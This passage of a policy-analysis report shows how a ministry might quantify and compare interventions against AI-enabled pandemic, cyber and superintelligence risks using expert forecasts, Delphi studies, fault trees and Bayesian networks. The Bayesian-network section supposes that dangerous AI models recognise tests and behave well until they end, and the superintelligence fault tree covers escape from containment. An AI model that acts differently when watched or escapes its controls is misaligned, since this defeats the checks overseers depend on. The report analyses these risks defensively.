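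Medians can also hide what individual experts think a measure would achieve. Three invented experts could produce exactly the study's 1.25 and 0.4 per cent:

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 0.2% | 1.05 points |
| Expert C | 4% | 3.9% | 0.1 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

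Subtracting one median from the other gives 0.85 points, although two of the three experts believe the safeguards do almost nothing. Analysts should first calculate the reduction each expert estimates, then combine them.

Disagreement about the baseline risk can matter more than disagreement about the safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later put a similar question to a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The median answer was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the panel answered 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter 1 per cent or more. If the safeguards removed two thirds of the risk in either case, they would save an expected 670 or more lives a year if the risk were 1 per cent, but only about three if it were 0.005 per cent. Changes to the safeguards' design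 are unlikely to alter their value by that factor of 200.

The forecasts with and without safeguards are better estimates of cause and effect than most, because participants assumed the same LLM capability in both. Still, if every major economy had a screening law in 2028, governments would probably be co-operating on other dangers as well, and an expert might lower the forecast for that reason. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* provides some reassurance, because its causal model gives a similar rise in risk from AI, from 0.15 to 1 per cent a year for epidemics caused by lone attackers, though on somewhat different assumptions.

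### How the forecasts fared

Most participants expected LLMs to reach the capabilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could already match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. A ministry that had planned around the median forecast would therefore have been at least five years late. LLMs had probably also reached a second capability from the scenarios, answering long questions about creating biological threats.

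o3 reaching that level doesn't show that the risk is now 1.5 per cent a year. Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel afterwards, and its median estimate was still 0.3 per cent, even though their definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The panel was made up of different people, and some may not have known about the test. But the gap suggests that a conditional forecast may be a poor guide to what a panel will believe once the condition is met.

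The later survey accompanied a randomised trial, which gives a rare chance to compare experts' beliefs about AI and biology with a measured result. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI-driven biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory with minimal instruction. The three core tasks, all relevant to reconstructing a virus, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus in cells. Active Site randomly assigned some novices to use only the internet and the rest to use LLMs as well. The LLMs dated from summer 2025, and some ran without their biosecurity safeguards.

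| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded without LLMs and four with them. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that LLMs doubled a novice's chances, but it is strong evidence against the panel's expectation that more than a quarter of the LLM group would succeed.

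So one group of forecasters underestimated how soon LLMs would do well on a written test, and another overestimated how much LLMs would help at a laboratory bench. These errors are compatible, because a novice with good advice may still handle the cells badly. In contrast to the trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training performed at or above expert level on biology tasks at a computer when they had LLMs. An analyst who asks experts how risk depends on a test score is relying on them to judge how well test results predict laboratory results, and in this case they judged it badly. The trial doesn't show what newer models can do.

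Virologists made the worst predictions, although they know the most about such work. There were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so their poor result isn't a reason to leave them out. They can explain how an attack might fail, which superforecasters may not know. A ministry would probably do best to include both groups on its panel and look at their predictions separately.

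After three months, Parry and colleagues told the panel the trial's result and asked again about outbreaks. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions by then, which may explain some of the narrowing. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18 per cent before they knew the result, close to everyone else's, so skill at predicting the trial doesn't show who is right about the epidemic.

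The panel also forecast the risk of an outbreak given different results from future trials. If a quarter of novices with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without, the median forecast would be 0.7 per cent. If half of those with LLMs succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. Experts in the earlier study gave a similar figure, 1.25 per cent, for a case in which LLMs enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This agreement on similar questions counts in favour of the method, though both panels could be making the same mistake. Officials can use such forecasts to judge whether another trial would be worth its cost.

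### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

There is no comparable study of the ministry's AI testing unit. One large recent expert elicitation on AI ranks risks rather than interventions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

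The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, without further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 above 5 per cent. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

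| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The intervals indicate how much the average might change if Saeri and colleagues had drawn another panel from the same kind of people. They don't show the range of individual opinion, which was widest on the probability of catastrophe, the point that matters here. The intervals also don't account for an unrepresentative panel. Some participants nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do. They also note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher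 probabilities than superforecasters do.

The procedure may have influenced the answers too. In the later rounds, the form already contained each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Experts could also read one another's comments, along with AI-written summaries.

The table doesn't show that mitigation would remove about ten points of risk from dangerous capabilities, because the experts weren't told which mitigations to assume. Saeri and colleagues kept the description brief because they feared that a figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They concede that different experts may have imagined different policies. A ministry would need to know what the mitigations were to work out their cost-effectiveness.

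The size of each reduction is weak evidence of which risks are easiest to reduce. The probabilities of dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation each fall by between 39 and 44 per cent, so those that start higher fall by more percentage points. The probability for competitive dynamics, meaning the pressure on developers and states to race, falls by 58 per cent, which might be a sign that experts consider this risk more tractable. Saeri and colleagues say that their design can't separate tractability from a high starting point or from measures already under way. They also say that they did not ask which mitigations would work, which should be implemented, or how tractable each risk is.

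Even as a ranking of risks, the results depend on the scale. Three risks tie for first place with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, although their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6 to 21.5 per cent. Averaging treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor, which is far from true for a ministry that counts deaths, since "substantial" harm begins at one casualty and "catastrophic" harm at a million. The thresholds for catastrophe are also inconsistent with each other, because a million deaths at $7 million per life are worth $7 trillion, seventy times the financial threshold.

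Experts' rankings of risks also depend on how the question is asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24, but twentieth by severity.

### Checking whether the probabilities fit together

Analysts can test a set of forecasts for coherence, which means checking whether one person could consistently believe them all. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

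1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85 per cent.

The five risks in the table alone would give a 63 per cent chance that at least one occurs. Even with pragmatic mitigations, 24 independent risks of 5 per cent each would give a 71 per cent chance.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. Some categories overlap. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, the result would plausibly count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Separate events can also share a cause. For example, a race between developers could lead to careless releases and concentrate power in the winner. The published averages are consistent with an overall chance anywhere from 21.5 per cent to near certainty. It would be 21.5 per cent if every other catastrophe happened only in futures where dangerous capabilities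 also caused one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel provides a rough comparison. It was asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event at 62 per cent by 2050 and no more than one in four by 2031. This event ought to be more likely than a catastrophe in the Delphi study, because it requires far fewer deaths and has the same financial threshold. Yet the Delphi panel gave nearly as high a probability to dangerous capabilities alone, over a slightly shorter period.

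Three explanations are possible. The Delphi categories may overlap almost completely. Much of the probability may come from gradual or intangible harms, such as a loss of democratic norms, which the institute's question leaves out. Or the Delphi panel may have been more pessimistic. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each average comes from between 34 and 163 people, and the averages together may not match any one expert's beliefs. Also asking the experts for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

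When risk categories overlap, adding up an intervention's benefits in each one counts some prevented catastrophes twice. Under pragmatic mitigations, the estimated probability of a catastrophe drops by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and about nine for weapons and cyberattacks. If half of the catastrophes prevented in the weapons category also fall in the dangerous capabilities category, the mitigations lower the probability of a catastrophe in either category by about 14.5 points, not 19.

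### Rating measures and research areas

Experts find it easier to agree on whether a measure helps than on how much. Experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected agreed on layered defences against biological misuse of AI, including model safeguards and DNA order screening, but said that uncertain data and practical laboratory skills make it hard to measure how much AI adds to anyone's biological capability. Their agreement supports keeping DNA order screening on the ministry's list but doesn't justify any particular budget for it.

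Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study in which experts would rate mitigations for effectiveness and tractability. This method would also suit research areas, since nobody can say what a project will discover and a rating from 1 to 5 is quick to give. Combining the ratings is harder. Suppose experts give one research area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another area 2 and 3. Multiplying the ratings puts the second area ahead by 6 to 5. But if each step on both scales stands for a tenfold difference, the first area is ten times as promising. Unless the analysts define what a step means, the ranking may result from an arbitrary choice of scale.

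Ratings also describe a whole field, whereas the ministry has to decide where to spend its next $50 million. Experts may rightly call the control of AI agents the most important problem in AI safety, but if every capable researcher already has a grant, more money will achieve little. The people who know a field well enough to rate it often depend on it for their jobs, so analysts should at least compare their ratings with those of researchers in neighbouring fields.

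Ratings are useful for cutting a long list of measures down to a few, and experts can then give conditional forecasts about each of those at a stated cost. Experts who struggle to forecast a change in the chance of catastrophe could forecast a more immediate outcome, such as how often a testing unit would catch a dangerous model before release. Forecasting every combination of measures is rarely feasible. The ministry's five proposals have 31 possible combinations, so a panel considering two dangers would need to make 62 forecasts for a single budget, and more if the budget varied.

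## Modelling the path from intervention to harm

The panel needs all 62 forecasts only because it judges each combination of proposals as a whole. Analysts can shorten the work with a causal model, which breaks the path to a catastrophe into events that experts can assess separately. The experts estimate the probability of each event with and without the proposal that would affect it, and a computer calculates how any combination of proposals would change the final risk. The result depends on whether the analysts have included the right events and linked them correctly.

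### Fault trees

An analyst builds a fault tree by starting from the harm, called the "top event", and working backwards to the events that could cause it. Logic gates join these events. Under an AND gate, every event has to happen, so if the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Under an OR gate, one event is enough, and for two independent events with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

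*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study split a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities into an estimate for the whole accident.

The ministry could do the same for an engineered pandemic in the next ten years. Suppose three things have to happen: a capable group makes a serious attempt (20 per cent), it obtains a pathogen (50 per cent), and the outbreak escapes containment (10 per cent). Multiplying them gives 1 per cent, the advisers' baseline. The middle event has an OR gate below it, because the group could buy synthetic DNA (25 per cent) or steal a pathogen from a laboratory (one in three). The DNA checks act on only one of these routes:

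| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Group buys the DNA | 25% | 10% |
| Group steals a pathogen | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Group obtains a pathogen by either route | 50% | 40% |
| Pandemic within ten years | 1% | 0.8% |

The checks make a successful purchase 60 per cent less likely but remove only a fifth of the risk, because theft is still possible. That fifth corresponds to the two million expected lives in the advisers' original estimate.

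The calculation assumes that groups refused by a DNA company do not try harder to steal. If some of them do, and the chance of theft rises to 40 per cent, the checks reduce the risk only to 0.92 per cent, a benefit of 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.2. An analyst has to anticipate this reaction and add it to the calculation.

### Event trees

An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. In the ministry's example, an engineered outbreak starts with a probability of 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5). Health officials then detect it early or late, and either contain it or fail to. Suppose that they have an even chance of detecting it early, and that containment fails 4 per cent of the time after early detection and 16 per cent after late detection.

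| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Early detection, outbreak contained | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.96 = 4.8% |
| Early detection, outbreak spreads | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.2% |
| Late detection, outbreak contained | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.84 = 4.2% |
| Late detection, outbreak spreads | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.8% |

The probabilities of the two paths on which the outbreak spreads add up to the same 1 per cent. If sequencing waste water raised the chance of early detection to 75 per cent, the total would fall to 0.7 per cent. An event tree is the more natural choice for measures that act after something has gone wrong. It also lets the analyst estimate a separate death toll for each path, which matters because even a contained outbreak may kill thousands.

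### Bayesian networks and shared causes

Simple trees become awkward when one condition affects several events. In a Bayesian network, analysts draw an arrow from each event to whatever it influences. They give each event a table with a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. If they add boxes for decisions, such as whether to fund a testing unit, the network becomes an influence diagram.

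Suppose a developer's own checks miss 20 per cent of dangerous AI models, and the ministry's testing unit would also miss 20 per cent. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of dangerous models get past both. But some models may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Say that a fifth of dangerous models do this, and that each check misses 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Each check on its own still misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, but the share that gets past both is now

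0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13, or 13 per cent.

Suppose there is a 1.5 per cent chance over the decade that someone builds a model that would cause a catastrophe if released. With the developer's checks alone, the risk of catastrophe is 0.3 per cent. The testing unit would lower this to 0.06 per cent if its misses were independent of the developer's, but because some misses share a cause, it lowers the risk only to about 0.2 per cent. This is a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points, as the ministry's advisers originally assumed. An analyst who overlooked the shared cause would have estimated a reduction of 0.24 points.

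The shared cause also affects which intervention to fund next. A second testing unit that worked in the same way would reduce the share of dangerous models that pass every check from 13 to about 10 per cent. Research that halved the number of models able to recognise tests would reduce it to under 7 per cent. An analyst who assumed that the checks fail independently would expect the second unit to cut the share from 4 to 0.8 per cent, and would see no reason to fund the research.

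Analysts can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its likely cause. If a dangerous model has passed the developer's checks, there is an 80 per cent chance that it recognises tests (0.16 out of 0.20), so the ministry's unit would miss it 65 per cent of the time.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk treat the quantities in them as independent, which they think is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But the difficulty of estimating such links is a reason to keep models small. Five quantities have ten possible pairwise links and ten quantities have 45, and experts would have to guess the strength of most of them.

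### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies these methods to the loss of control over AI. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence. The model covers only cases in which people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself, a process known as takeoff, until it could dominate the world.

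Below the top event, an AND gate joins two branches. On one branch, the superintelligence gains that power, which requires three conditions: such a takeoff is possible, someone creates a seed AI, and containment fails. On the other, it acts unsafely, which also requires three: people fail to make its goals safe, it doesn't make them safe itself, and nothing deters it. Removing any one of the six conditions prevents the catastrophe. Further layers break some of them down, and five kinds of intervention enter there:

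| Intervention | Where it enters the tree |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Creation of each type of seed AI; building a superintelligence without containment |
| Enhancing human abilities | Limits on a slow takeoff |
| Restrictions built into the AI | Escape from containment |
| Other AIs that keep it in check | Escape from containment |
| Encouraging safety research | 30 ways in which attempts to make its goals safe could fail |

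Barrett and Baum treat each event in their tree as either true or false. They assign no probabilities, leaving those to later work because many were highly uncertain. A funder can use the tree to help see where a proposal is supposed to act, but not to rank safety research against review boards.

Barrett and Baum were also unsure of the logic in one part of the tree. Developers might make an AI's goals safe with measures built in before takeoff or with measures taken during it. If either kind is enough, both have to fail before the goals are unsafe, so the failures belong under an AND gate. If both kinds are necessary, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so the gate should be an OR. They label it "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability.

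The choice between an AND and an OR gate here greatly affects the estimated risk, and more precise failure rates would not show which gate is right. If each kind of measure has an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, the goals end up unsafe 9 per cent of the time under AND and 51 per cent under OR. Research that cut one of the failure rates to 20 per cent would lower that risk by three percentage points under AND and seven under OR.

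Anyone who assigns probabilities to the conditions for a catastrophe also has to account for shared causes. If a catastrophe requires six independent conditions, each with a 50 per cent chance, its probability is only 1.6 per cent. But a developer in a hurry may neglect both containment and safe goals, which makes the true probability higher.

### A map of disagreements about AI

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project started from disputes among AI researchers. Its members mapped hypotheses about questions such as how suddenly AI would improve, and marked which conclusions depended on each one. Two people who disagreed about the danger could then trace their disagreement to its source.

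The members planned to turn the map into a quantitative model to guide decisions. They would collect probabilities from experts, and users could replace any of them with their own. A computer would then calculate, for example, the chance that a given safety approach prevents a catastrophe. Even a user who distrusted the final figure could see how the value of the approach would change if computer hardware improved faster than expected.

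The project seems to have stopped well short of this. Its 2022 summary report still described the quantitative model as a longer-term plan, and no finished version appears to have followed. Such a plan is difficult partly because a map of disputed hypotheses is most detailed where people disagree most, and those are the places where it is hardest to agree on probabilities.

### Two current proposals

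*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came out in September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. It compares two newer proposals, which their developers have applied to cyberattacks.

One model comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Analysts choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a method, and use crime statistics to estimate the yearly harm without AI. They then use benchmark results and ask experts how each part of the estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task. The result is a range of yearly losses.

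The other proposal uses Bayesian networks to decide when the risk from an AI system has become intolerable. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves and found that many rely only on what a model can do. Microsoft's thresholds, for example, refer to "meaningful uplift" for a low-skilled attacker without giving a figure. A regulator could instead define the threshold as a probability, such as a 1 per cent yearly chance that AI-enabled phishing causes more than $10 billion in losses, and require an audit once the network's estimate passes it. Jackson and colleagues work through phishing as an example but don't propose a definitive threshold.

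Such a network needs evidence about AI systems, attackers and defences, and for each event it needs a probability for every combination of causes. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it is hard to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

The two proposals are more similar than their descriptions suggest, since SaferAI also writes its scenarios as Bayesian networks. The main difference is that SaferAI follows one chain of attack in detail, while the threshold proposal covers a wider system, including defences. A ministry that wants to know what a defence achieves would find the wider model more useful, if someone could estimate the numbers it needs. The workshop paper's lead authors also led work on both proposals, so their comparison isn't independent.

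### A worked model of cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the SaferAI method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each of them,

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into smaller companies, steal their data and encrypt the originals for ransom. To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 200 that carry out ransomware attacks. They assume that 40 per cent of these groups target companies of the right size, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. Each group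 makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

Some risk models calculate an attack's chance of success by splitting the attack into steps. For each step, experts estimate the chance that the attackers succeed, given that they completed the step before. This accounts for some of the dependence between steps. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges. Each draw uses a single expert's figures for all the steps, so an expert's consistent pessimism carries through the whole attack.

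Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change these quantities, and nine agreed. The ransomware model alone could require 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used an LLM to simulate the experts for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the LLM's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the LLM's.

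In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected loss. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The fall was also partly an artefact of the simulated experts often giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, although they think the models can help set priorities.

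The models do not estimate the effect of any mitigation. They leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers get full use of the AI, either by evading its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access.

That factor should apply only to the extra harm from AI. Suppose a scenario causes losses of $100 million a year without AI and $250 million with it, and safeguards would deny AI access to 60 per cent of attackers. If those attackers carry on as they did before AI, the loss is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 250 = $160 million, a saving of $90 million. Multiplying the whole $250 million by 0.4 would overstate the saving as $150 million.

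Murray and colleagues also hope that defenders will concentrate on the steps where AI helps attackers most. Those steps are a reasonable place to look, but defences may not work best there. In a formula that multiplies four quantities, halving any one of them halves the loss. The ministry needs to know which is cheapest to halve, and the models don't include that information.

### Scope, validation and updating

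Analysts can model only a few of the ways AI might cause harm. Murray and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, and they say that wholly new kinds would need a different approach. They also measured average economic loss, whereas someone concerned with catastrophe wants to know about rare, extreme losses. They acknowledge that their method handles these poorly.

Many estimates of this kind may therefore be lower bounds. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for comparing interventions but less suitable for declaring a system safe. This seems to overrate their usefulness for comparing interventions that act on different scenarios. In a model with several ransomware scenarios and no novel attacks, a measure against ransomware will always look better than one against novel attacks.

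Validation is harder still, because there are no records of AI catastrophes to compare a model with, as there are for floods. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources disagree widely about the damage, and criminals seldom report their failures. As AI becomes part of everyday crime, it will also be harder to find out what attackers could have done without it.

Researchers can at least test single links. Active Site's laboratory trial tested the link between access to an LLM and a novice's success, and the forecasters had badly overestimated its strength. Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the result changes. In the ministry's pandemic tree, lowering the chance of a serious attempt from 20 to 2 per cent divides every risk by ten, but sequencing waste water still removes one and a half times as much risk as the DNA checks. A ranking that stays the same when the inputs change is more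 useful, but it may still be wrong, because varying the inputs won't reveal an event that the analysts left out.

A model also goes out of date. Workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update it not only on fixed dates but also when the evidence changes, for instance after the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new type of attack. To know what to update, analysts need a list of the model's assumptions and the evidence for each. Participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

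### Exposed assumptions and false precision

Supporters of these models argue that numbers make disagreements easier to find. If one of the ministry's advisers puts the risk of an engineered pandemic at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, they may argue about the total for years. By working through the tree, they might discover that they differ only on how likely a serious attempt is. That disagreement affects the DNA checks and the sequencing of waste water equally, so they could still agree on how the two compare. They would still disagree about the AI testing unit, which achieves more per dollar than the DNA checks on the second adviser's figures but less on the first's.

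Similarly, a reader who doubts Murray and colleagues' figure of ten ransomware groups can see that it rests partly on the assumption that 40 per cent of groups both steal and encrypt data. The researchers' sources conflicted on this percentage, and they chose the number that was easiest to use. A reader could not have found such a weakness in an expert's statement that the risk was "high".

The objection to detailed models is that they can make guesses look like measurements. If ten factors are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. If all the errors point the same way, it will be wrong by a factor of about a thousand. A minister told that the expected loss is $163 million may not ask about the ranges behind that figure. Several workshop participants warned of a false sense of accuracy and doubted that more complex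 models were worthwhile with the data available.

The workshop's answer was to build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the models give different estimates of the size of a risk but rank three interventions in the same order, the ranking is still useful. It is less useful if the models rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts, because they can then share the same errors.

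Breaking a risk into parts improves on estimating the final probability directly only if people know more about the parts than about the whole. For ransomware they probably do, since there are court cases, ransom payments and surveys of victims. In the ministry's pandemic tree, officials could test how often DNA companies turn away a suspicious order but can only guess how many groups will try. In Barrett and Baum's tree, the chance that containment of a superintelligence fails is about as hard to estimate as the chance of the catastrophe itself.

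## Choosing a set of interventions instead of a ranked list

Once the ministry has an estimate for each proposal, it can divide each benefit by its cost, rank the proposals by the result, and fund them from the top down until the money runs out.

Funding options in order of benefit per dollar produces the largest possible benefit if the options are divisible, independent and small. Divisible means that half the money buys half the benefit, and independent means that the benefit of one option doesn't depend on which others the ministry funds. Under those conditions, officials can gain by moving any dollar from a worse option to a better one that still needs money. Options that can't be split are less of a problem if each costs little compared with the budget, because little money is then left over. A charity that distributes bed nets to thousands of villages comes close to meeting these conditions,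 but a ministry with five large proposals doesn't.

### Options that can't be split

Suppose a budget of 10 and three options that officials must either fund in full or not at all.

| Option | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Z | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |

Officials who follow the ranking buy X and get a benefit of 12. They have 4 left in the budget, which is not enough for anything else. If they bought Y and Z instead, they would get a benefit of 18.

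The best set for a small budget also may not be part of the best set for a larger one. With 6 to spend, the best choice is X. With 10, it is Y and Z, and with 11, it is X and either Y or Z. Working down a single ranked list can't give the right answer for every budget, so a ministry shouldn't settle its ranking before it knows roughly how much money it will have.

The same thing can happen with the ministry's pandemic proposals. Suppose sequencing waste water costs $60 million, while the DNA checks and the respirators cost $50 million each. In the ministry's causal model, sequencing lowers the risk from 1 to 0.7 per cent and the DNA checks lower it to 0.8 per cent. Suppose the respirators would also lower it to 0.8 per cent. Sequencing achieves the most per dollar, but it leaves $40 million, which is too little for any other proposal. The DNA checks and the respirators together use the whole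 $100 million and lower the risk to 0.64 per cent. Officials could do even better by shrinking a proposal. If a $50 million sequencing programme kept five sixths of the effect, that programme and the DNA checks would lower the risk to 0.6 per cent.

With five proposals, officials can compare all 32 possible sets on paper. Thirty proposals give more than a billion possible sets. Software can search these quickly if the benefit of a set is the sum of its proposals' individual benefits, but often it isn't.

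### Overlapping options and options that need each other

If two independent safeguards each stop half of the catastrophes that reach them, the first would lower a risk of 8 per cent to 4 per cent, and the second would lower it to 2 per cent. An adviser who assessed each safeguard separately would find that each lowers the risk by four percentage points, and would add these up and report that the risk had fallen to zero.

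Because of this overlap, it can be right to buy only one of two identical safeguards. If the same money could remove three points from another danger, the ministry should buy one safeguard and then spend on the other danger. Officials can usually deal with overlap by recalculating the benefits of the remaining options each time they choose one.

Recalculating doesn't help when neither of two options works alone. Suppose attackers can buy a pathogen's DNA or steal the pathogen from a laboratory, and will use whichever route is open. Closing only one route achieves nothing, but closing both removes the whole risk. Officials who assess the options one at a time will give each a benefit of zero and never choose either. The pair therefore belongs on the list as a single option, like the testing unit and its legal right of access.

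Experts can't check every pair for such effects, since thirty options have 435 pairs. A fault tree helps to narrow the search. Measures that act on events under an AND gate tend to overlap, because blocking any one of the events is enough, while those that act on events under an OR gate tend to reinforce each other. In the ministry's pandemic tree, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining a pathogen by purchase or theft. Ending purchases would lower this by about 17 percentage points and ending thefts by 25, a total of 42. Ending both would lower it by the full 50, even if attackers never switched routes.

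### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who have too many options to estimate one by one often score whole problems instead. They ask how much good it would do to solve the problem (importance), how far extra effort would go towards solving it (tractability), and how little others already spend on it (neglectedness). If funders define the three factors carefully, the product is an estimate of benefit per dollar:

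(benefit ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending ÷ dollars)

The middle terms cancel, leaving benefit divided by dollars.

Suppose a country spends $100 million on reducing its 5 per cent AI risk, and that doubling the spending would remove 4 per cent of the risk, or 0.2 percentage points. It also spends $50 million on reducing its 1 per cent pandemic risk, where doubling the spending would remove 10 per cent of the risk, or 0.1 points. AI is five times as important, but it is less tractable and less neglected. As a result, the extra spending would reduce risk by 0.1 points per $50 million for either problem.

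Where the money goes can matter even when scores are equal. If every further doubling of spending solves the same share of a problem, an extra $100 million removes 0.2 points when all of it goes to AI, about 0.16 when all of it goes to pandemics, and about 0.22 when the ministry splits it between them. Such scores measure the effect of the next dollar, so they will change as a ministry spends a large budget.

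The scores can also mislead a small funder. Counting neglectedness in a problem's favour assumes that early money achieves more than later money. That is wrong if a project needs a minimum size to work. A testing unit with two employees, for example, would be too small. A field may also be neglected because nobody has found a way to make progress in it. And since funders score each problem separately, the scores don't account for overlap or for measures that need each other. They are useful for deciding which problems to examine, but officials then need estimates for particular measures.

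### Priority scores and shared weaknesses

Many government agencies and companies use simpler scores and fund measures down the list until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that this is inconsistent with choosing the set that does the most good whenever the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, as they often are. Cox finds this fault in scoring systems for terrorism, environmental hazards, weaknesses in computer systems and business risks. These systems don't account for correlations or spread money across measures that would fail for different reasons, so he would replace them with methods that optimise the whole portfolio.

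Ranking measures individually can favour ones that fail in the same cases. Suppose a ministry can afford two of three equally priced measures against dangerous AI models. Two are testing units, each with a 60 per cent chance of catching a given dangerous model. The third is monitoring after release, which has a 50 per cent chance. The testing units rank highest, but if they miss exactly the same models, buying both gives only a 60 per cent chance of catching the model. With one testing unit and independent monitoring, the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent.

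The criticism is weaker when the measures address separate dangers of equal size. The two top-ranked measures would then avert 1.2 dangers on average and the mixed pair 1.1, whether or not their failures were correlated. A ministry that cares only about the expected total could follow the list, but one that especially wants to avoid complete failure might still choose the mixed pair.

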